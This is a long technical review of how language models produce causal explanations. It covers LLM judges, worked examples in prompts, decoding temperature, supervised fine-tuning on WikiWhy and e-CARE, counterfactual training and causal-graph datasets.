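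Plausibility is defined here as sounding right or seeming believable, regardless of truth. If it influences preferences separately from correctness, a fluent false explanation can be preferred to a true but awkward one, which is a risk for anyone who relies on preferences to measure quality. The result comes from mathematics and logic, where a reader can often check each step. Plausibility might matter even more for causal explanations, because few readers can check from memory what coal smoke does to the lungs.

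### Language models as judges

Most of the attribute scores in that study came from language models acting as judges. A researcher puts the explanation and a description of the criterion into a prompt and asks the model for a score or a verdict. Scores from three such judges led to partly different conclusions about what people like. On one set of questions, one judge's scores suggested that conciseness made an answer more popular, while another's suggested that it made an answer less popular. Li, Ganti and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting the results of each.

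The main reason to use a model as the judge is cost. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that three human verdicts on an explanation cost about $0.60, while one verdict from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, costs $0.017. The explanations were about why images persuade people, and the judges decided whether the image supported each one. Human raters also accepted 238 (96.4%) of the 247 explanations that the model accepted. In 33 of the 42 disagreements, the model rejected an explanation that most of the raters accepted. A judge like this is useful for picking out good explanations, but it will underestimate how many there are.

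How well language-model judges agree with people depends heavily on the criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) is the closest study to this report's subject because it deals with explanations of why a computer program failed. The judges mostly agreed with people on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, but people also disagreed with each other about that. The study used 24 explanations and 12 participants, so it can show a pattern but not a precise rate of agreement.

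*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found similar differences for explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Kappa between judges and people was 0.86 for whether the explanation named the right task, 0.75 for the quality of the description, and 0.48 for the soundness of a plan to test the explanation. Human raters also agreed less with each other on that last criterion.

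The evidence from law is more discouraging. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three language models to score legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among three human annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet each model's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. Agreement among the models therefore doesn't prove that they are right, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

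Part of the weak correlation must come from disagreement among the human annotators. If single annotators agree at 0.09, the average of three is still mostly noise, and even a perfect judge could correlate with it at only about 0.5. But the annotators and the judges ranked the three prompting methods in the same order, so the judges were more reliable for comparing methods than for scoring single cases. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared judges with a single legal expert and found a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 in the better settings, but on only 30 documents.

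A judge that does well on average can also have specific weaknesses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one answer had a planted flaw. The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better. On 139 difficult pairs, each shown in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer both times in 71% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 39%. Another test used hard pairs in which the flawed answer was padded to about twice its length. The share of pairs that a judge got right both with and without the padding ranged from 11% to 85%.

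Researchers can address the first weakness by presenting every pair in both orders, and the second by comparing explanations of similar length. Omissions are harder to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall on the 139 pairs, but when the planted flaw was a missing qualification, it chose the better answer only 37% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate overall, scored 52%. There were only 30 such pairs, and the interval around the 37% reaches just past 50%, so Claude may have been no worse than chance. Even chance performance would be a serious fault in a judge of causal explanations, because "B because A" can be fluent, brief and true, yet flawed only because it leaves out the steps between A and B.

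## How do worked examples in a prompt draw out the steps?

Exemplars work because a language model predicts every token from all the text before it. Suppose a prompt contains some exemplars D, then a new cause C and a new effect E, and ends with the label "Explanation:". The probability that the model continues with an explanation made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ is

p(x₁ | D, C, E) × p(x₂ | D, C, E, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | D, C, E, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

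where the bar means "given".

Exemplars affect these probabilities through attention, the part of the network that lets it use information from earlier tokens when processing a later one. At the last "Explanation:" label, the network can use the earlier "Explanation:" labels and the sentences that follow them. Without exemplars, the label could just as well introduce a dictionary entry or an exam's answer key.

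The exemplars contain nothing about coal in Turkey, so the words about smoke and illness must come from the new cause and effect and from what the model learned in training. Each token the model writes then affects the next prediction. Once it has written "air pollution", for example, a sentence about lungs becomes more likely. Exemplars also influence when the model stops. If every explanation in the prompt is a sentence or two long, the model's own will probably be about that long.

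### From chain of thought to causal explanation

Researchers were already getting models to write down intermediate results before 2022. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scratchpads", which Nye and colleagues used mainly for tasks involving computer programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could get models to write out such reasoning in ordinary language, with no further training.

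An ordinary example in a prompt consists of a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues put the reasoning between the two. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, while theirs first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They wrote eight examples like this by hand and used them for four of their five mathematics benchmarks. With these examples, the largest GPT model and the largest of Google's PaLM models each solved more than twice as many problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights did not benefit, because their reasoning was fluent but illogical.

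The researchers then altered the examples to find out why they worked. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots removed the benefit, so the extra computation that comes with a longer output wasn't enough. The benefit also disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, so the model apparently had to write the steps first and then use them to reach the answer.

This last result shows how different causal explanation is. When Ho and colleagues adapted chain-of-thought prompting for WikiWhy, they put the cause and effect in the prompt and had GPT-3 write the explanation last. Since no answer follows the explanation, exemplars help only if they improve the steps.

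### The exemplars in WikiWhy

Ho and colleagues used four worked examples, each with a labelled cause, effect and explanation. In one, the cause is the tight schedule for writing the film *Boruto: Naruto the Movie*, and the effect is that Hiroyuki Yamashita felt under pressure. The explanation has three sentences: it is hard to be creative on a strict timetable, the film had to be good as well as finished quickly, and these two demands put stress on Yamashita.

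The other three exemplars are about red maple buds, the production cost of aluminium, and Homer P. Rainey, whom the University of Texas fired in 1944 for his liberal views. Their explanations are looser than the one in the Boruto exemplar. The Rainey explanation is a single conditional sentence, that if a university is conservative it wouldn't want liberals on its staff, and it doesn't establish that the University of Texas was conservative. The aluminium exemplar lists better technology, cheaper energy, a favourable exchange rate and cheaper alumina as causes, but its explanation covers only the technology. A model that imitates these exemplars will write short, informal explanations and may leave things out.

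### Choosing the most likely words

With the same four exemplars, the quality of GPT-3's explanations depended on how the program chose each token. A setting called temperature, T, divides the model's scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p = e^(l/T) / Σ e^(l/T)

Suppose the explanation so far is "Burning coal", and the candidates for the next word are "pollutes", "releases" and "costs", with invented scores of 3, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.5, they are about 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always picks "pollutes".

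Human-judged correctness was 66% with greedy decoding and 48% at temperature 1. Ho and colleagues suggest that explaining relies on a model's most likely associations, whereas higher temperatures suit creative writing. Errors also accumulate, so if each token has a 1% chance of sending the explanation off course, a 30-token explanation has a 26% chance of going wrong somewhere. The model then has to continue from the mistake. For example, after "Burning coal costs", it will probably write about money instead of illness.

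With such small samples, an 18-point gap would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two settings were equally good. But GPT-2 also did slightly better with greedy decoding, as did GPT-3 on the test set, measured by ordered F1 score (0.329 against 0.308).

The panel usually judged even GPT-3's greedy explanations worse than the human ones. It preferred the human explanation in 58% of comparisons and GPT-3's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest.

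### When the model also has to find the cause

In the harder version of the task, where GPT-3 received only a "why" question, human-judged correctness was 14%. Ho and colleagues then split the work among three programs. A keyword search found a Wikipedia passage, a reading model extracted the cause from it, and GPT-3 explained the link without seeing the passage. Correctness rose to 38.7%.

Much of the difficulty, then, lay in finding the cause. The search program ranked the right passage first for 81% of the questions, but mistakes by the search program and the reading model still gave GPT-3 the wrong cause to start from in some cases. An appendix to the paper compares these settings with GPT-3's results at temperature 1, so 48% may be a fairer baseline than 66%. In that case, supplying the cause by search and reading recovered most of the loss.

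The 14% figure probably understates what GPT-3 could explain. A model could correctly explain how influenza causes lost working days in Turkey and still fail, because the raters were looking for an explanation involving coal.

### "B because A"

When GPT-3 wrote only "B because A", Ho and colleagues took this as a failure of reasoning rather than a misunderstanding of the task, because they had hand-picked exemplars without this mistake. GPT-3 also explained some apparently difficult links well but failed on easier ones, though it always wrote fluently.

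The exemplars are weaker evidence for this than Ho and colleagues suggest, because some of them nearly restate the link between cause and effect. The explanation for the maple buds begins with a useful fact, that red stands out from a distance. It then adds that if the buds are red, you can see them from a distance, which repeats the cause and effect in a different order. The aluminium explanation ends in much the same way. A model that copied the second half of either exemplar would restate the link instead of explaining it.

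GPT-3 also had less guidance than the people who wrote the reference explanations. They were told not to merely restate the link between cause and effect, but GPT-3's prompt, as printed, lacks that instruction. The model had to infer the rule from four examples that don't follow it strictly.

The failures on easy links may also occur because the more obvious a link is, the less there is to say about it. Asked why a tight schedule put someone under pressure, many people would answer that there wasn't much time, which only restates the cause. Restatements may therefore be most common where the steps are most trivial, which would make the model appear to fail on easy questions.

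Ho and colleagues don't report how often GPT-3 restated the link, but their panel rejected 34% of its greedy explanations as incomplete or unsatisfying, so at most 34% were restatements. Since the panel found 96% of the explanations valid, most of the rejected ones contained nothing false but explained too little. Either a gap in GPT-3's knowledge or a tendency to stop early could explain this. A simple test would be to add the human writers' instruction to the prompt, or to ask "why?" again after each restatement. If the missing steps then appeared, that would show GPT-3 had already been able to write them.

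### What exemplars contribute

An exemplar shows a model the layout of an answer, the kind of content it should have, and possibly a method for working it out. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, tried to separate these by changing one part of the exemplars at a time. They mainly used a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on three tasks:

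| Exemplars | School mathematics | Sports | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without steps | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 |
| Correct steps | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 |
| Steps with placeholders | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 |
| Wrong steps | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 |
| Bare patterns, such as equations without words | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 |

In math problems, replacing the numbers in the worked examples with Greek letters made almost no difference, and neither did using false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7. Equations without words did not help. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the steps mainly show a model what to put in its output, rather than how to solve the problem. PaLM could already add, and the examples prompted it to write out its sums in sentences.

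The sports task fits this conclusion less well. The model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The correct steps are that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. When the exemplars assigned activities to the wrong sports, accuracy fell to 46%, below random guessing and below exemplars without steps. The steps in this task are facts, and the answer depends on whether they match. Causal explanations also consist of facts in words, so false steps in their exemplars may do more harm than false sums do in mathematics.

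Wei and colleagues had reported large gains from exemplars with reasoning, but mostly on mathematics and other tasks with definite procedures. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tried them on reading. Their tasks were to combine two facts from a short invented text, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages that included misleading ones, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each model between 6 and 32 exemplars, depending on the task, and tested it on 250 examples. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained or lost when the exemplars had an explanation before each answer:

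| Model | Invented facts | Wikipedia passages | Does one sentence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 | +2.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-3 (original) | −2.4 | +5.0 | −2.9 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +4.7 | +6.5 |

Only text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, gained on all three tasks. Ye and Durrett could not explain why, because OpenAI hadn't published how it differed from InstructGPT. The version of GPT-3 that Ho and colleagues call "DaVinci-002" was apparently the same model. If so, the WikiWhy results come from a model that responded unusually well to explanations in its prompt, and may not apply to other models from the same year.

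Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations themselves. On the invented facts, 91.6% of text-davinci-002's explanations were true to the text, and 85.2% supported the answer that followed. For OPT, the figures were 77.2% and 47.2%. OPT learned from the exemplars to write explanations, but often gave an answer the explanation didn't support.

Worked examples can also help a model apply a strategy to cases the examples don't cover. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with a guessing game in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. In each experiment, the player sees three identical objects, such as white striped squares, changes the colour, shape or texture of one, and finds out whether choosing it earns a reward. Only one of these properties matters in any game. After three experiments, the player sees three new objects, one with a unique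 colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture, and has to choose the one that earns a reward.

The model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three properties ever mattered, for example colour and shape. The researchers then tested it on games in which the third mattered. Chinchilla succeeded only if the example games included explanations of each result ("The rewarding dimension must not be color") or reasoning before the final choice. Either helped, but the results were most reliable with both. Without them, it had some success with the properties in the examples but didn't generalise to the new one.

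The explanations probably helped by stating the results as rules. Chinchilla wrote an explanation after each experiment, and it stayed in the prompt, so by the final choice the prompt could include a statement that this game rewards a unique texture. Chinchilla had to do more than copy the layout of the examples, because texture had never been the right answer in them.

But the experiment used favourable conditions. The researchers chose each set of examples from ten candidates by testing them on 20 games. Performance was also noticeably worse when the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right property. The game tests whether a model can discover a cause by experiment, which is a different skill from explaining how coal leads to lost working days.

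### Models that no longer need exemplars

The 2020 version of GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so examples were the natural way to specify a task. Later models were also trained on requests paired with good responses, a process called instruction tuning. They can explain the steps when simply asked, as GPT-4 did in the e-CARE tests by Gao and colleagues and nine models did in tests by Allein and colleagues.

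Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought before every answer, even if the prompt doesn't ask for one.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether exemplars still help instruction-tuned models with mathematics. Models such as Qwen2.5-72B usually did at least as well without exemplars, once the researchers had corrected a flaw in the standard scoring program. The program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without exemplars put their answers in a box, as the prompt asked, and sometimes wrote more afterwards, which made exemplars seem more helpful than they were. Replacing half of the tokens in the exemplars with "XXX" also made little difference to these models. Older or very small models, including LLaMA2-7B, still solved more problems with exemplars.

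For capable models, the worked examples mostly set the format of the answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models have already learned so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) report larger benefits in *From Observation to Intervention*, which compares hand-written exemplars with a request to reason step by step in two small instruction-tuned models. On GSM8K, exemplars raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.0% to 79.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 81.9% to 87.0%. Qwen's accuracy also rose from 74.4% to 86.8% on a sports task like Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's, but hardly changed on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions (79.0% to 79.5%). Cheng and colleagues had found no such gain on GSM8K with the same Qwen model. Different prompts or ways of extracting the answer could explain the disagreement, and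 may also account for part of the gain on sports.

The evidence on reasoning models is also mixed. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five models high-quality worked examples relevant to each problem, and the models did worse than with no examples. Two of the five had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If examples act on a model much like a little extra training, as some theorists argue, those two should have benefited from seeing more of R1's reasoning.

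*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found the opposite on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. One exemplar was usually best, and two or three often did worse than one. The paper reported a 467% improvement for a 32-billion-weight model. That is possible only if the model solved fewer than 18% of the problems without help, so the weak baseline may explain as much of the improvement as the good exemplar does.

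Exemplars still matter for base models, which haven't yet had instruction tuning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that the quality and length of exemplars could substantially change scores on reasoning tests. Longer worked solutions generally helped, but on harder problems exemplars could limit how long the models reasoned. Some recent base models solved difficult problems at least occasionally without exemplars, while others did much worse without them.

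Most of these tests are about mathematics. In an older study, *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison on causal tasks, testing 28 models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 46 tasks. No prompt was best for every task, but three examples improved results across a range of models, and examples with hand-written reasoning particularly helped the strongest ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples did little better than a plain question. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the examples' benefit to a consistent answer format, the effect Cheng and colleagues later found in mathematics.

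*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) tested worked examples on artificial causal chains of different lengths. Performance peaked with one example and fell with more, apparently because a prompt with several examples looked less like the training data. When the test chains were close in length to those in training, extra examples did not lower performance.

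None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 had people rate causal explanations written with and without worked examples. The results from mathematics suggest that a current instruction-tuned model would need worked examples mainly to match a particular length and style. Matching length and style could by itself raise a model's F1 score on WikiWhy, so a comparison there would need human raters.

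## How does fine-tuning teach a model to produce the steps?

The most common kind of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce a given target for each input. Here the input is a cause and its effect, and the target is the reference explanation.

### The training objective

The training program shows the model the input and then the reference explanation, one token at a time. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of the reference:

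L = −Σ log p(xₜ | C, E, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one of 0.01 adds 4.61. For Tom and his heated copper block, the calculation might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Token | Copper | is | a | good | thermal | conductor | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
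| Loss | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The total is 4.75. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to the next examples. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and fine-tuning usually takes two to ten epochs.

The loss raises the score of the reference token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. "Heat" could also begin a good explanation of Tom's burnt fingers, but training lowers its score as much as that of an equally probable word that couldn't.

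During training, the model always continues from the reference's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. When it later writes an explanation by itself, it has to continue from its own words, but it has had no practice in recovering from its mistakes.

### Why the model picks up length and style

The loss has no separate term for truth. Suppose one model hasn't learned whether copper conducts heat well and gives "good" and "poor" a probability of 0.5 each, which adds 0.69 to its loss. A second model has learned the fact but puts most of its probability on "The heat" as the opening of the explanation. It gives the actual first word, "Copper", a probability of only 0.02, which adds 3.91. If the two models do equally well on the other tokens, the model that lacks the fact has the lower loss.

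The model learns when to stop in the same way, because the end of the text is also a token. In WikiWhy, 64% of the reference explanations stop after one sentence. If the model can't tell from the cause and effect which explanations run longer, it will minimise its loss by stopping after one sentence 64% of the time, even if many of the links need more steps.

Fine-tuning also passes on faults in the reference explanations. Ho and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model might write "B because A" only because some annotators did so and nobody caught it.

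A model can predict "good" better if it has learned something about copper, and over thousands of examples such knowledge lowers the loss. But a fact about copper may help with only one or two explanations, while words such as "is" and "a" appear in nearly all of them. Style is therefore much easier than content to learn from a small dataset.

### GPT-2 on WikiWhy

Ho and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiWhy, which has 7,397 entries for training, 1,004 for development and 1,005 for testing. They also gave it token-type embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, and GPT-2 normally adds together one for the token itself and one for its position. A token-type embedding is a third list, shared by all tokens in the same part of the input:

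input to the network = token + position + type

When the cause, the effect and the explanation each have their own type, the network doesn't have to infer from punctuation where each part begins. Those three are the obvious types for this task, but Ho and colleagues mention only "additional structural support" and don't list the types they used.

The panel of students found 86% of GPT-2's best explanations fluent and 88% concise, but only 52% valid and 10% correct. The model had learned to write short, grammatical statements of the right kind, but about half of them contained something false or illogical.

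The amount of training text helps to explain this. At about 1.5 steps per entry and 17 tokens per step, the training explanations contain fewer than 200,000 tokens, about as many as a long novel. They cover subjects from music to natural science, so a test question, such as one about the boulders on the dwarf planet Ceres, will seldom closely resemble any of them. GPT-2 therefore had to have learned the relevant facts before fine-tuning.

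### Learning to explain and to choose

Du and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on e-CARE for ten epochs and found the same gap between form and content. Its explanations had a BLEU score of 32.0, close to the score of human-written explanations, but raters accepted only 20% of them, far fewer than of the human-written ones. In one test example, a doctor tells Tom to eat food containing vitamin C because he wants to prevent cancer. GPT-2 explained that vitamin C is a naturally occurring amino acid found in many foods. Like other e-CARE explanations, this is a short general statement about something in the question, but vitamin C isn't an amino acid and the statement doesn't mention cancer.

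The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-2 to answer e-CARE's multiple-choice questions as well. For each question, this model first scores the two possible cause-effect pairs. It then writes an explanation for the pair it considers more plausible. The loss combines both tasks:

L = (1 − λ) × L(choice) + λ × L(explanation)

with λ set to 0.1. The table compares the result with copies of GPT-2 that trained on one task only:

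| | One task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy lost under attack (points) | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Explanations accepted by raters | 20.0% | 26.5% |

The attack adds a small disturbance to the embeddings of the input, in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest. A model that relies on superficial cues should lose more accuracy than one that does not. Du and colleagues conclude that learning to explain and learning to choose help each other.

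The results suggest this but don't establish it. Correct choices rose by 1.6 points on 4,264 questions, and accepted explanations rose by 6.5 points on samples of 200. Each gain is about 1.5 standard errors, and a difference that large would arise by chance roughly 12% of the time. That calculation covers only chance variation in the test sample. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different random order can also change its accuracy, and Du and colleagues report only one figure for each model.

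The training schedules differed too. The model that only chose trained for three epochs in batches of 64 questions, or about 700 weight updates. The model that did both trained for five epochs in batches of 32, or about 2,300 updates. Longer training alone could account for a gain of 1.6 points. It can't account for the better explanations, because the model that only explained trained for ten epochs, twice as many as the model that did both, though ten may have been too many.

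The attack result is even weaker. The difference of 0.9 points is small, and disturbing the embeddings doesn't correspond to any real change in wording, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would cope with a rephrased question.

Du and colleagues also trained BERT, an older model that classifies text, on e-CARE before fine-tuning it on other tasks. Its accuracy on COPA, a smaller set of questions about causes and effects, rose from 70.4% to 75.4%, and it improved on three other datasets. BERT doesn't write explanations, so the gains probably came from e-CARE's multiple-choice questions.

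### Training on the links or on the whole chain

If a model learns that coal pollutes the air and that polluted air makes people ill, it might work out that coal makes people ill. It might also reason in the other direction, from the overall link to the steps that make it up. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested both directions with Phi-3 mini, a small model from Microsoft.

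One of their problems is about a party where the host hands out sweets. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10 himself. Suppose Anna gets 7, Bill 8 and Dave 3. The factual question is whether Dave is happy, and he is. The counterfactual question is whether he would still be happy if Anna were not, and he wouldn't, so Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's.

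A model has to answer both questions correctly to recognise this. If it gets 80% of each kind right, it may get both right in anything from 60% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its mistakes coincide. Hüyük and colleagues therefore use two kinds of score. The error rate is the average share of wrong answers to the two kinds of question. The inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which the model's pair of answers implies the wrong relationship. It averages over four relationships:

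- Necessity: cause and effect both occurred, and the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
- Sufficiency: neither occurred, and the effect would have occurred with the cause.
- Absent necessity and absent sufficiency: the corresponding relationships for cases in which only one of the two occurred.

Hüyük and colleagues compared three ways of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to both kinds of question. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the model's own answers and makes correct ones more probable relative to incorrect ones. The third is DPO on pairs of answers, where the better pair gets more of the four relationships right. They call this third method causal consistency feedback.

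They also used three problems that were more realistic than the puzzle, about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school arithmetic. The table gives the average error rate on these as a fraction of the untrained model's, so 0.60 means 40% fewer errors, and anything above 1 means that training increased errors. A, B and C are events, where A causes B and B causes C.

| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised | DPO | DPO on pairs |
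|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested relationship | The same | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| A→B and B→C | A→C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| A→C and A→B | B→C | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A→C and B→C | A→B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Another cause of the same effect | | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Another effect of the same cause | | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |

Hüyük and colleagues conclude that training generalises much better from the links to the whole chain than from the whole chain to a link. This was true in the puzzle, but in the realistic problems the model did clearly worse only when it had to work out the first link, A→B. It worked out the second link about as well as it worked out the whole chain. The inconsistency rates follow the same pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 0.93 of the untrained model's when the model had to work out the first link, and 0.51 and 0.53 in the other two cases.

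The averages also cover different problems. The cancer problem, for example, is included in the figures for working out a link but has no test of the whole chain. The arithmetic problem has both tests. On that problem, supervised fine-tuning cut the error rate from 36.8% to 25.7% for a whole chain, but only from 50.7% to 47.6% for a link. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but only for one problem.

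No model learned from the whole chain alone, since the training for a missing link always included the other link. The difficulty also depends on whether A has an effect on C that bypasses B. In versions of the puzzle where it did, models trained on A→C and A→B could hardly work out B→C. Their training didn't show how much of A's effect went through B.

The counterfactual questions were important throughout. After supervised fine-tuning on factual questions alone, errors only fell to 82% of their original level on the relationship the model had trained on, and to 86% when the model trained on the links and was tested on the whole relationship.

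These models learned to answer yes-or-no questions in worlds whose rules the prompt sets out. If the result carries over to explanations, training on single links, such as "burning coal leads to air pollution", might prepare a model for long chains better than training on causes paired with distant effects. The yes-or-no experiments are only weak evidence for this, but it would be easy to test.

### How many explanations a model needs

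Human explanations are expensive to collect, so it matters how many a model needs and whether what it learns carries over to new datasets. In the study that tested the Acceptability score, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned about 700 versions of two models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to give an answer and explain it. They varied the number of training examples from 1 to 128 for each possible answer and also trained on the full datasets. They then tested the models on 19 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

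The training explanations came from e-SNLI, where people explain whether one sentence follows from another, or from e-FEVER, where GPT-3 explains whether evidence supports a claim. Human raters scored explanations from 13 of the models on a scale from 0 to 1. T5 scored 0.679 after training on 64 e-SNLI examples per answer (192 in total) and 0.678 after training on the whole dataset. With only 120 rated explanations per model, the two versions of T5 could still differ modestly, but the remaining examples evidently added little.

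Fine-tuning on more e-SNLI examples made OLMo worse. Its score fell from 0.643 with 128 examples per answer to 0.408 with the full dataset, a drop much too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it adapts to new data. There was no such drop with the full e-FEVER dataset, where OLMo scored 0.656.

The skill only partly carried over to new tasks. After training on 128 e-SNLI examples per answer, OLMo's explanations averaged an Acceptability score of 0.565 on e-SNLI's test questions and 0.303 on the 19 new datasets. With e-FEVER as the training data, the scores were 0.367 and 0.307. Quality also fell as the tasks became less like the training data. T5, trained on all of e-SNLI, averaged 0.44 on other tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, 0.29 on fact-checking and 0.20 on finding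 errors in summaries of long news articles. Part of that fall may come from the score itself, because its developers trained it on explanations like those in e-SNLI.

The human ratings have a different bias, because raters saw only explanations that accompanied a correct answer. Their scores therefore measure only how well a model explains its correct answers. None of the 19 datasets requires a model to explain the steps between a cause and an effect, and T5 had already been trained on similar tasks before the experiment. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model the form of a causal explanation too, but a model that lacks the facts would presumably need far more.

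### When training on reasoning does harm

Developers often train small models on reasoning written by a larger model, hoping to improve their answers. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliably this works. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with reasoning before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to the right answer.

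Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, but it fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Many of those 11 were tasks the model already did well without reasoning, such as classifying the topic or sentiment of a text.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They had each model answer every question ten times, took the most common answer and treated its share of the ten as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

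ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Answers that a model gives with 90% confidence but gets right only 60% of the time have a gap of 0.3.

Training with reasoning gave better calibration than training on answers alone in 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five that improved most, four of them in mathematics, the average ECE fell from 0.506 to 0.059. Across all tasks, changes in calibration followed changes in accuracy closely:

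improvement in ECE = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.05

By this formula, calibration improves unless accuracy falls by more than about 6 points. Some of the relationship probably comes from how calibration is measured. If a model gives the same answer all ten times, its confidence is 100% and its ECE equals its error rate, so any gain in accuracy lowers the ECE by the same amount.

To find out why training on reasoning can lower accuracy, the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless tokens of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the reasoning had caused the drop. They then examined 100 questions that only the model trained with reasoning got wrong. The reasoning was illogical in 57% of these and missed the point of the question in 18%. In another 23%, it merely restated the problem, much like "B because A". In the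 remaining 2%, the model reasoned correctly but gave an answer that didn't match.

Such mistakes affect the answer because the model reasons before it answers. In e-CARE, the model chooses before it explains, so a false explanation can't change that choice. The explanations can help only by changing the weights during training, which may be why their effect was so small.

### Training on causal graphs

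Some newer work has models write out a causal graph, a list of variables with arrows from causes to effects, before they reason. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training set for this called CausalDR. Its questions come from CLadder, a benchmark of questions about causes in small invented worlds.

In one of these worlds, whether a husband sets the alarm affects both whether his wife sets it and whether it rings, and the wife's choice affects the ringing too. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring apart from his influence on his wife. When the husband doesn't set the alarm, the wife does so 74% of the time. If she sets it, his setting it as well raises the chance of ringing from 54% to 86%. If she doesn't, he raises it from 8% to 41%. The direct effect is therefore

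0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) = 0.32

and the answer is yes.

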